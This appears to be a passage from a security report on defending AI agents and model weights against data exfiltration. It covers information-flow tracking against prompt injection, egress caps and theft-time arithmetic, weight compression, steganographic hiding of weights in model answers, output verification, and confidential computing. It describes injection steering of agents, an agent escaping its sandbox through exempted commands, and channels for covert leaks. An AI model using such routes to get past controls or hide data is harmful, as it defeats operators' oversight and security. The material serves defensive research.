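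Under the system's confidentiality rule, the agent can send data over a channel only if everyone who can see the channel is allowed to read the data. A separate integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that mixes the two is untrusted. The system permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The confidentiality rule doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent, but it limits what the injection can achieve.

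The crudest way to apply these rules is to separate the tools that read private data from the tools that write to the network. Once the agent has read something private, the system disables its public network tools for the rest of the task. This is easy to check, but the agent can barely do anything after reading a few files and emails. That happens because a language model works from a single running text, called its context. A system that can't tell which parts of the context influenced an answer has to give the whole answer the strictest label of anything in the context.

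CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models, a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns specific values, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a policy function checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. An instruction hidden in a message can change the address that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policy can also refuse to send private data to an address that came from an untrusted source.

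FIDES lets its planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If it needs information from the contents, it can query an isolated model that answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text.

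### A private file and a web address

*Tether* (2026) deals with the same problem for an agent that uses a shell. In its example, a user wants the agent to check a private list of servers and upload harmless status reports to GitHub's API at api.github.com, but the list itself must not go there.

Suppose the agent reads the file and then requests a URL at api.github.com. A proxy with a plain allowlist permits the request because that host is on the allowlist. The proxy checks only the host, so its decision doesn't depend on whether the agent has read the file or whether the URL ends with a line copied from it.

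Under the tracking rule, the server list carries a label that allows only the operations team to read it. Once the model has read the list, everything it writes carries the same label, including the web address. GitHub isn't on the operations team, so the system refuses the request. It should refuse if the address contains a server name, but not if the agent only wanted a public page of release notes. Holding the list in a variable lets the system tell these cases apart, because the model can write the release notes address without having seen the list.

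| Request after the agent has opened the file | Plain allowlist | Tracking, model has read the contents | Tracking, contents held in a variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted site, address taken from the user's request | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Permitted site, address includes text from the file | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Unlisted site, address taken from the user's request | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

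The last row is a reason to use both controls. A confidentiality rule allows public text to go to an unknown server, but that server may reply with malicious instructions or software.

*Tether* decides what to block by tracing system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files or use the network. The agent may upload its status report as long as the report contains only public data. If the agent copies the server list into the report, the report inherits the "sensitive" label and Tether blocks the next upload. The label also carries over when data is copied through temporary files. Uploads of unrelated public files still go through.

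### Measured security and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES without policy checks. When FIDES used policy checks, the benchmark's own scoring counted three successful injections, which a manual review reduced to none.

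The next table gives the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under policy checks. Costa and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would more naturally compare it with the unprotected agent, which completed about 84% of tasks on average, against 50% for FIDES. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o, which often handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Better models won't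 recover all of the loss, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

The perfect security score also depended partly on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where injections will appear, so it has to either mark more data as untrusted and complete fewer tasks, or mark less and accept some risk.

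In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran the banking tests on CaMeL with newer models. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 task runs without its policy checks and 18 of 48 with them. It resisted 239 of 240 attacks with the checks off, and every attack in the 231 attacked runs that finished with them on. Most of the protection on this benchmark therefore came from separating the two models, while the policy checks prevented many tasks from being completed and stopped very few extra attacks. The checks may be more useful against an attacker who studies the system, because the benchmark's attacks weren't designed to defeat this separation. The samples are also small, so each completion rate has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

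Garby and colleagues argue that the loss isn't inevitable. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Randori writes its plan before it sees any untrusted data, and the plan can include explicit exceptions that let a particular untrusted value affect an action. In both failures, the user asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file that the attacker had already replaced. Labels can't prevent this, because the user did ask the agent to act on the file's contents.

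Labels can also miss information that reaches an attacker without being copied. If an agent sends a message only when an account balance is high, the message reveals something about the balance even if its text is harmless. The FIDES guarantee deliberately excludes such indirect flows because blocking them all would disable too many tools. The 2026 paper *Ghost in the Agent*, which proposes a rival tracking method, reports that FIDES missed 23 of 40 indirect flows and flagged 94 of 140 harmless cases on the paper's own test set. CaMeL tries to track indirect flows, but Garby and colleagues found gaps, including one in the loop that retries a failed plan, which runs outside the label tracking. Each refusal can reveal one bit of a secret, so unlimited retries could reveal all of it.

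### Which designs survive code execution

CaMeL and FIDES are defences against prompt injection. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES on the assumption that the model and the agent's configuration are trustworthy and that the attacker controls only data that tools read. CaMeL tracks values inside its own interpreter. Neither system can follow data inside a shell command that a tool starts. Hostile code that finds an open network route can also send a file without making a tool call. An agent with shell access therefore still needs a sandbox, even if it uses one of these defences.

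TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is designed for a much more hostile setting, in which the agent's model may itself be helping the attacker. The agent has to write its actions in a restricted form of the programming language Scala, and a compiler checks the code before it runs. Secret text arrives in a wrapper, which can be opened only by functions that have no access to files or the network. The compiler rejects any function that opens the wrapper and also sends a web request.

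Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, and neither leaked a protected secret. Without the wrapper, the weaker model, MiniMax M2.5, leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them directly or under a false pretext. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, MiniMax solved slightly fewer issues with TACIT (41.7%) than with ordinary tools (43.3%). The leak tests were designed for the property that TACIT guarantees, and that guarantee weakens when the agent starts an outside program, because the compiler can't check what the program does. Coding agents will often run into this limit, since build tools and test suites are outside programs.

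Other designs put the labels in or near the operating system, where they can follow any program. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which marks a process when it opens a sensitive file. The mark spreads to files the process writes, programs it starts and programs it exchanges data with. A marked process can send data only to destinations that follow from the user's request. *Flowsh* (2026) combines a file-access monitor with a network proxy and keeps the labels on files between sessions, so an agent can't escape them by waiting for a later session.

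The table applies the earlier levels of compromise to these designs. It assumes that the sandbox and its rules are correctly configured.

| Design | Injected text only | Code in the sandbox | Root on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-deny sandbox, proxy on the same machine | Blocks unlisted destinations | Blocks unlisted destinations | Fails |
| Default-deny network, proxy on another machine | Blocks unlisted destinations | Blocks unlisted destinations | Still blocks them if the host has no other route |
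| CaMeL and FIDES | Restrict the flows they track | Fail without a sandbox underneath | Fail |
| TACIT | Restricts access to wrapped secrets | Holds for checked code, not for outside programs | Fails |
| Labels in the operating system | Restrict marked programs | Designed to hold | Fail |

### Lost functions, exceptions and upkeep

A strict network boundary breaks some ordinary tools. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers and plain SSH (a common way to log in to other machines) can't connect even to permitted hosts, because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. Docker, which runs software in containers, doesn't work there. On macOS, several cloud command-line tools may fail to verify certificates. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains to allow may take trial and error, and the list changes whenever a project adds a supplier or a package host moves. GitHub lets repository administrators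 add their own entries unless the organisation forbids it, which saves central staff some work but makes the combined list harder to review.

Information-flow rules need labels as well as lists. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. TACIT needed about 1,000 lines of reusable code, plus a few hundred for each new set of tools. Labels also accumulate. In Argus, a label lasts for the whole session and passes back to the agent through tool output, so reading a secret once restricts every later command. CaMeL detects a forbidden step only when it reaches it, perhaps after hours of work. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this wasted work by checking some rules against the whole plan before it starts and returning any violation to the model for repair.

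When a restriction breaks a tool, the usual fix is to exempt the tool, but the exemption can undo the restriction. Claude Code lets users name commands that run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access and no network proxy. Anthropic warns that if such a command runs a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it without restrictions. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) found a similar problem with labels. The goal was to let a compiler use part of a research program's source code without letting the agent read it. In the closest existing system, the compiler inherited the agent's restrictions and couldn't open the files. Exempting the compiler made the build work, but the agent could then run the compiler and read the protected code in its output.

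## The case for limiting how much can leave, and its test on model weights

An allowlist can fail through one exempted tool, or through one permitted site where the attacker has an account. An egress cap limits how much data may leave an environment in a given time, so it doesn't depend on closing every such route. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Enforcing the cap requires counting bytes at a place that the attacker can't control or get round, but it doesn't require recognising stolen data or judging where it is going.

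Limiting how much data can leave suits model weights, which are far larger than the answers a chatbot sends out. A company can in principle set a limit high enough for the answers but low enough that copying out the model would take weeks or months. The limit still holds when an attacker has root on the machine that stores the weights, provided a separate device enforces it.

### From RAND's report to Anthropic's controls

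In 2024 the US research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues. The report's five security levels describe the attackers that a laboratory can probably withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies at level 5, according to the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). Also in 2024, Greenblatt proposed upload limits for data centres that serve models, based on the same difference in size, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains.

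Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks suspicious. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls with the release, many of them standard practice elsewhere, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the bandwidth controls more experimental. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before being detected, which implies that they weren't yet that low.

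To limit outgoing traffic, Anthropic's staff first had to find out what was leaving and why, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company described the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, in case protecting the weights eventually requires them.

Anthropic has since said little about how tight the cap is. Its February 2026 risk report lists egress controls first among ten notable security measures and says they make large thefts slower and easier to detect, but it doesn't give the limit. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that bandwidth limits were on the company's list again six months later. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six, so outside readers can't tell whether the cap has exceptions.

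The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest of the five levels, calls for hardware to limit everything that leaves a "Weight Enclave", the isolated environment that holds the model, so that the limit still applies if the software fails to detect an attack. Systems that need a lot of data from the model should sit inside the enclave, where their traffic doesn't count against the limit. The standard states that this approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If it isn't, the operator needs other controls.

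### What a daily limit does to a theft

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, work with a hypothetical model of 1.8 trillion parameters, chosen to resemble GPT-4. At 16 bits per parameter, its size is

1.8 × 10¹² × 16 = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits = 3.6 terabytes.

Suppose the data centre may send out 10 gigabytes a day, a little under one megabit per second. A full copy of the model then takes 360 days to leave. If the thief first compresses it 32-fold, to 112.5 gigabytes, the theft takes about 11 days. The 40-byte cloud key still leaves in less than a millisecond.

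The cap has to cover the whole data centre. Many bandwidth limits don't, because they are meant to keep a service running smoothly. *SNAS* (2026), for example, describes a data platform with a separate limit for each compute node, set to balance customers' performance against the need to protect the infrastructure. Rinberg and colleagues consider a thief who has compromised 10,000 servers and sends a different ten-thousandth of the model from each. If every server could send 10 gigabytes a day, the entire 3.6-terabyte model could be sent out in 52 minutes.

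Customers' answers also have to fit under the cap. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages, or 30 kilobytes, a day, so a 10-gigabyte daily cap would cover about 333,000 users. A service with 100 million daily users would send out 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the model. Rinberg and colleagues, citing RAND, say that traffic in and out of an inference provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Under a 300-gigabyte daily cap, a thief who used the whole allowance could take the full model in 12 days, or the compressed one in 9 hours. A popular service can spread its users over several data centres with a cap on each, but each site needs its own copy of the model, so a thief inside several sites could take part of it from each.

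However, the thief wouldn't normally get the whole allowance. If the operator has set the cap close to ordinary demand, customers' answers use most of it, and a thief who crowds them out will cause failures that customers notice. To avoid this, the thief can use only the spare capacity and whatever they can hide inside the answers.

The value of the delay depends on how good the monitoring is. If defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the thief each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. Brown and colleagues assume p is 0.1%. At that rate, a 360-day theft succeeds 70% of the time. If p is 1%, the 360-day theft succeeds only 3% of the time, but the compressed 11-day theft succeeds 89% of the time. A company with weak monitoring therefore gains little even from a cap that takes a year to beat.

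### How far a thief can shrink a model

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, commonly by a factor of two and sometimes four. Compressing them much further tends to make their answers worse, and any method that needs a lot of computation to unpack the weights would slow down every request. A thief can tolerate both problems, because they have to unpack the model only once, away from the defender's network, and can then repair much of the damage with further training. That training is expensive by the standards of someone running a chatbot, but far cheaper than training a large model from scratch.

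Brown and colleagues tested this on two open models from the Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their method replaces small groups of weights with references to a table of typical groups. After unpacking the smaller model, they trained it on 1 billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.014% of the 7 trillion used in its original training. They then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

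The last column of this table applies each level of compression to the 1.8-trillion-parameter model under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day. It assumes that a model more than a thousand times larger would compress just as well.

| Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Time to leave under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 56.5 | 360 days |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 46 days |
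| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 26 days |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 13 days |

At 1.15 bits, the model lost only 1.6 points. AQLM, a leading compression method for running models efficiently, scored 23.5 at the same size, no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues also gave the repair training to a model with random weights, which scored 25.6, so the repaired model's knowledge came from the compressed weights, not the extra training.

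The larger model did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits per parameter and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the experiment can't show whether its size or the shorter training caused the worse result. The paper's best benchmark results come from a model far smaller than any a thief would want.

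The abstract nevertheless claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The upper end depends on Llama-3-70B. Brown and colleagues report very little numerical difference between its original and compressed weights even at 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. However, they didn't run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models, and a model with small errors in its weights can still give bad answers. Their time estimates also use 32-fold compression, slightly more than they tested on MMLU. At 28-fold, the small model had already lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing.

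A more cautious planning figure is one bit per parameter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary 2024 work, by two of the same researchers, which found that compressing a model this far is likely feasible if the thief can retrain it. The 1.8-trillion-parameter model would then fit into 225 gigabytes and take about 22 days to leave under the 10-gigabyte cap. A defender who plans around the full 3.6 terabytes would overestimate the available time by a factor of 16.

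Brown and colleagues also looked for ways to make weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made the compressed version only 3–10% more costly. Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model computes, so that fragments stolen at different times don't fit together. They found that a thief could undo much of the rearrangement for a single layer, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

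They preferred a watermark, a hidden 128-bit record of when and where a copy of the weights was in use. Adding one took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short round of further training. They didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it. A watermark can help trace a stolen model but doesn't prevent the theft.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If the network lets out only properly formatted answers, a thief on the server has to hide the weights inside them. Hiding data in material that looks innocent is called steganography. The thief would also need accounts with the service to receive the altered answers.

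Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days such a theft would take as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits that each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. They set N at no more than 200,000, or 0.2% of 100 million daily users, because they expect a larger number to attract attention. They set s at no more than one bit in ten. With text alone and no compression, these upper limits give

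T = 2.88 × 10¹³ / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days.

The table repeats the calculation for services that also produce images, sound and video.

| What each account receives per day | Model uncompressed | Model compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
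| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output makes even more difference than compression. The SL5 standard assumes that outputs are small, which is false for a service that sends hours of sound and video. Brown and colleagues suggest generating speech and images on separate servers, so that the connection from the language model carries only text. The shortest exfiltration times are the least realistic, because the formula leaves out the greater risk of detection when 200,000 accounts suddenly start working for a thief.

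Rinberg and colleagues want to reduce s, the share of the output that can carry stolen data, by having the provider recompute some of its own answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so another computer with the same model, prompt and seed should make almost the same choices. In their scheme, a gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server recomputes a random sample. The server can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating the answer. If a thief has changed the answer to encode pieces of the model, some tokens won't match the recomputed ones.

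Honest answers don't match perfectly either. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which a busy server adds them up. In the experiments, this left the next token undetermined at about 2% of positions. The verifier therefore has to accept every token that honest rounding could plausibly have produced. Let A_t be the set of acceptable tokens at position t, and |A_t| the number of tokens in it. A choice among |A_t| options can carry at most log₂|A_t| bits, so an answer that passes the check can hide no more than

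log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + … + log₂|A_ℓ| bits,

where ℓ is the length of the answer in tokens. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit.

With no check, a 500-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 8,300 bits of stolen data, because a thief could choose any token at every position, which gives 16.6 bits per token. If the verifier allows two choices at ten positions and one everywhere else, the thief gets ten bits. This limit applies to every possible encoding because it depends on the number of available choices, not on detecting suspicious patterns. The real verifier has to be more lenient, since it sometimes gives an honest token a very poor score. It accepts some unlikely tokens if they rank near the top of the model's own predictions, and the estimate of hidden data includes these extra choices.

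Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier left a thief less than 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. Because the verifier judges individual tokens, the higher rate could mean about five false alarms in every 500-token answer, and the lower rate about one in every twenty such answers. A security team could work with the lower rate, but at the higher one it would have to pool the alarms before investigating anything.

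A limit of 0.5% would slow theft at least 200-fold, so in the paper's example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Rinberg and colleagues calculated this from the amount of data that could get past the verifier and didn't stage a theft. The figure also assumes a thief who would otherwise fill all the outgoing traffic with stolen data, which even simple filters might notice. Against the more careful thief in Brown and colleagues' estimate, who hides one bit in ten, the slowdown would be perhaps a few tens. That is still a large gain, since a 20-fold reduction in s would lengthen the compressed text theft from 188 days to about ten years.

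The guarantee holds only if the verification server and its logs are trustworthy and the thief can't predict which answers the server will check. The scheme also assumes that data can leave only in the answers, so it doesn't limit covert channels such as the timing of messages. The experiments covered only ordinary text generation, and the table above shows that text is already the slowest route. The verifier detects altered answers but doesn't stop them unless the gateway holds each one until the check is complete.

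### Shrinking the answers to tighten the cap

An operator can also lower the cap by compressing what customers receive. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* starts with lossless compression, which lets the recipient restore the exact text. A language model predicts each next token, and the software gives likely tokens shorter codes. On a large set of chatbot conversations, this method reduced text to 18% of its original size with a general model, and to 10% when choosing among versions specialised by topic. Gzip, a common compression program, reduced it to 77%.

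If compressing answers tenfold lets the operator cut the cap from 10 gigabytes a day to 1, the same number of customers can still get their answers. A thief would then need 112 days instead of 11 to steal a model compressed 32-fold, which would restore much of the delay lost when the weights were compressed.

Answers also contain some unnecessary information. When the researchers asked Anthropic's largest model, Opus, to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the compressed size fell from 7.3% to 3.9%. The shorter solutions may be enough for a calculation, but a student may need the longer explanation.

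The ten bits in the title come from a version of Twenty Questions. A small model, Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to cross the boundary. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model could solve, Haiku then solved 23–72% on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones.

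These figures overstate what the ten bits contribute. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions and recovered almost as many problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, for example, it recovered 19% alone and 23% with answers from Opus. On a harder set of competition problems, it recovered 11% alone and 7% with Opus. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it couldn't in normal use. The results support the hope that small models can do more of the work outside the cap, but they don't show that ten bits can replace an answer from a much stronger model.

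The researchers suggest a layered design, in which the strongest model has the tightest output limit and a weaker gateway model writes the full answers for customers. Lossless compression looks closer to practical use, but the sender and recipient need identical predictions from the shared model, and the rounding differences that complicate verification can make the text impossible to decompress.

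A tighter cap still won't stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack. At 10 kilobytes each, they would total 100 megabytes, or 1% of the 10-gigabyte daily cap.

### When a cloud provider controls the network

A cap works only if the company that runs the network behind it can be trusted. Anthropic's February 2026 inventory lists its main models on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies own the buildings, machines and network equipment. A person with enough authority at one of them might redirect traffic around the cap, or copy the weights directly from a machine and carry them out on a disk, which counting bytes on an outgoing link would not detect.

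Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have protections equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, audit logs and safeguards against insiders. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Critics argue that these must include teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, since each company has physical access to the machines that run a rival's model and commercial reasons to want that model.

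Anthropic staff have replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in its partners' data centres too, but that theft backed by a provider's executives is outside the standard's scope. The standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It isn't clear from this definition whether a cloud provider's employee counts as an insider. The text attaches the exclusion to an entry for "internal employees", which favours the critics' reading that the exclusion covers only Anthropic's own staff.

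The reply about scope clarifies what Anthropic meant to promise, but it doesn't show that the cap would stop a determined provider from stealing the weights. Stealing them would carry enormous legal and commercial risks, and a provider's own safeguards may stop most of its staff from reading customers' data. Hardware that keeps weights encrypted even from the provider would be a more direct remedy than a cap. Without it, a customer has to trust the provider that the network limit works as described.

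According to the August commentary, Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways of copying its models. Its protections still do not cover state attackers with new attack methods, and it says no frontier developer can currently stop them.

### Published caps, audited flows and theft exercises

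A published cap would let outsiders calculate how long it would take to steal a real model's weights. They would need the daily limit for each data centre, how much of that limit ordinary traffic uses, and the model's approximate size. A company that fears helping attackers could give these figures to an independent auditor and publish only the shortest theft time they imply. The calculation should assume strong compression and a thief who can combine pieces from several sites.

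An auditor would also have to examine the exceptions to the cap. At 10 gigabytes a day, the company would need about a year to copy a 3.6-terabyte model to a new data centre. It therefore needs a faster route for deployments and backups, and a thief would look for that route first. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, without saying how many there were. An auditor could trace each fast route, find out who can open it, and check the count of outgoing bytes used to enforce the cap against a separate measurement.

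The most convincing evidence would come from staged thefts. Anthropic already uses internal attack exercises and outside penetration testers, but its May 2025 report gives no results for an attempt to remove a file the size of a model. Testers could place a file of random data, which can't be compressed, on a server that runs models. For the 1.8-trillion-parameter model at one bit per parameter, the file would be 225 gigabytes. They would start with root access to the server, try to get the file out and record how much had left when the defenders stopped them. A loss of 5 gigabytes would leave the defenders a wide margin, while the loss of the whole file would mean the cap had failed, whatever its official limit. Repeating the exercise at a cloud provider, with testers who have the same access as its engineers, would also provide some evidence on the dispute over insiders.

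## The case for encryption and credentials that are useless to a thief

A staged theft may show that a cap on outbound data keeps a 225-gigabyte model inside, but no usable cap will stop a 40-byte key. Scanners, allowlists and caps also have to work at the moment of transfer, and an attacker who fails once can try another route. The fourth approach is to make stolen data worthless, since some attempts will succeed. A thief gains little from a file they can't decrypt or a token that no server will accept from them, even if nobody noticed the theft.

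The approach would also have limited some of the careless leaks described earlier. If the 2,539 secrets that Apiiro found on public GitHub had been tokens with a 15-minute life, most would probably have expired before anyone came across them.

Current practice is far from this. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys (credentials for calling online services) in unencrypted environment variables. *AI Agent Threat Response* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that over 44% of the machines compromised in the credential-stealing campaign Shai-Hulud 2 held more than ten secrets each.

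### Encryption as a DLP action

When a DLP rule finds sensitive data in a transfer, it can encrypt the data and let the transfer go ahead. Companies do this in several ways, which protect against different people.

The simplest measure is to require an encrypted connection. Mail servers usually encrypt a message in transit if the receiving server supports encryption, and otherwise send it in plain text. A company can require TLS for mail to a particular partner, so that its server refuses to deliver the message without encryption. This stops an eavesdropper on the network between the two servers from reading the message, but doesn't protect it after delivery, because the receiving server decrypts it and stores it like any other.

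The email gateway can also encrypt a flagged message and require the recipient to prove their identity before reading it. This keeps out unintended readers, such as someone who was forwarded the message by a colleague. It works less well when the sender mistypes the address, because the stranger at that address becomes the approved reader. A company can reduce this risk by approving only readers at the contractor's domain.

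Rights management protects a file after delivery. The software encrypts the file with a new key and attaches a list of people who may read, edit or print it. It encrypts that key so that only the company's key server can decrypt it. To open the file, a reader's application sends the encrypted key to the server along with proof of the reader's identity. The server checks the list and, if the reader is on it, returns the key in a form the application can use. Someone who steals a copy from a USB stick or an online drive can't open it without signing in as an approved reader.

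The company can remove a reader from the list even after the file has left, which none of the controls in the earlier sections allow. The removal may not take effect immediately, because applications often keep permission to open a file offline. In Microsoft's service, that permission lasts 30 days by default.

| Action | Whom it stops | Who can still read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Forced encrypted connection | An eavesdropper on the network | Anyone with access to the receiving server |
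| Automatic email encryption | Someone who gets the message but isn't an approved recipient | Every approved recipient, including one approved by mistake |
| Rights-managed file | The holder of a stolen copy | Any program that runs with an approved reader's access |

The last entry in the table is the problem for AI agents. Suppose an agent has to summarise a protected contract. The key server approves the agent's account, and an application decrypts the text into memory. Hostile code running under the same account can then read the text and save it as an unprotected file. A "no copying" restriction doesn't stop the hostile code, because only the reading application enforces it. Disk encryption has the same weakness. It protects a stolen disk, but a running machine decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. The attacker can also use encryption to hide stolen text from a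 scanner.

Rights management is more useful for files that the agent never needs to open. An agent that maintains code has no reason to read payroll records, so the key server can refuse to give its account the key even if someone has left the files in a shared folder. Because the key server runs outside the sandbox, it can also limit how many files one account opens in an hour. Encryption used this way works as access control, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully the company has listed who may read the files.

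### Weights that only verified machines can decrypt

In the first section's example, an attacker used the stolen cloud key to copy a 4-terabyte backup of the model. If the company had encrypted the backup and kept the decryption key elsewhere, the copy would have been useless. But a server has to decrypt a model to run it, so the company also has to decide which machines may have the decryption key.

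Confidential computing lets the company base that decision on evidence from the hardware. The server's processor starts a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory so that the host's administrator can't read it. The processor then hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key tied to the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation, and the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model produces one too. The company's key server checks both signatures, compares the hashes with its list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. On NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, but the hardware blocks attempts to read that memory from outside.

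This matters to the dispute over cloud providers because, with confidential computing, a provider's engineer who has root on the host should find only encrypted memory and files.

Confidential computing slows models only modestly, at least those that fit on one GPU. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) compared an H100's performance with the protection on and off. For most typical queries, the overhead was less than 7%. Most of it came from encrypting data between the main processor and the GPU, and it fell almost to zero for larger models and longer texts, where the GPU spends more time calculating for each byte it receives. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters. A model with two trillion needs many GPUs that constantly exchange data, so its overhead could be quite different.

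The security guarantee has weakened since then. In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack that used a device costing under $1,000 to observe traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The chips encrypted that traffic, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, which let the researchers recover attestation keys from Intel hardware. With those keys, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a verified one, and the researchers showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's attestation for GPUs. A key server that relied on a forged attestation would send the thief the decryption key for the weights.

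The attack requires administrator rights and physical access to the server. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a company that runs its own guarded data centre, but it excludes much of what a customer might fear from a cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers.

In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that let a malicious host use software alone to interfere with programs inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD released patches, and a key server can refuse machines that lack them because attestations include the version of the processor's internal software. This check doesn't stop *TEE.fail*, because an attacker with the attestation key can claim any version.

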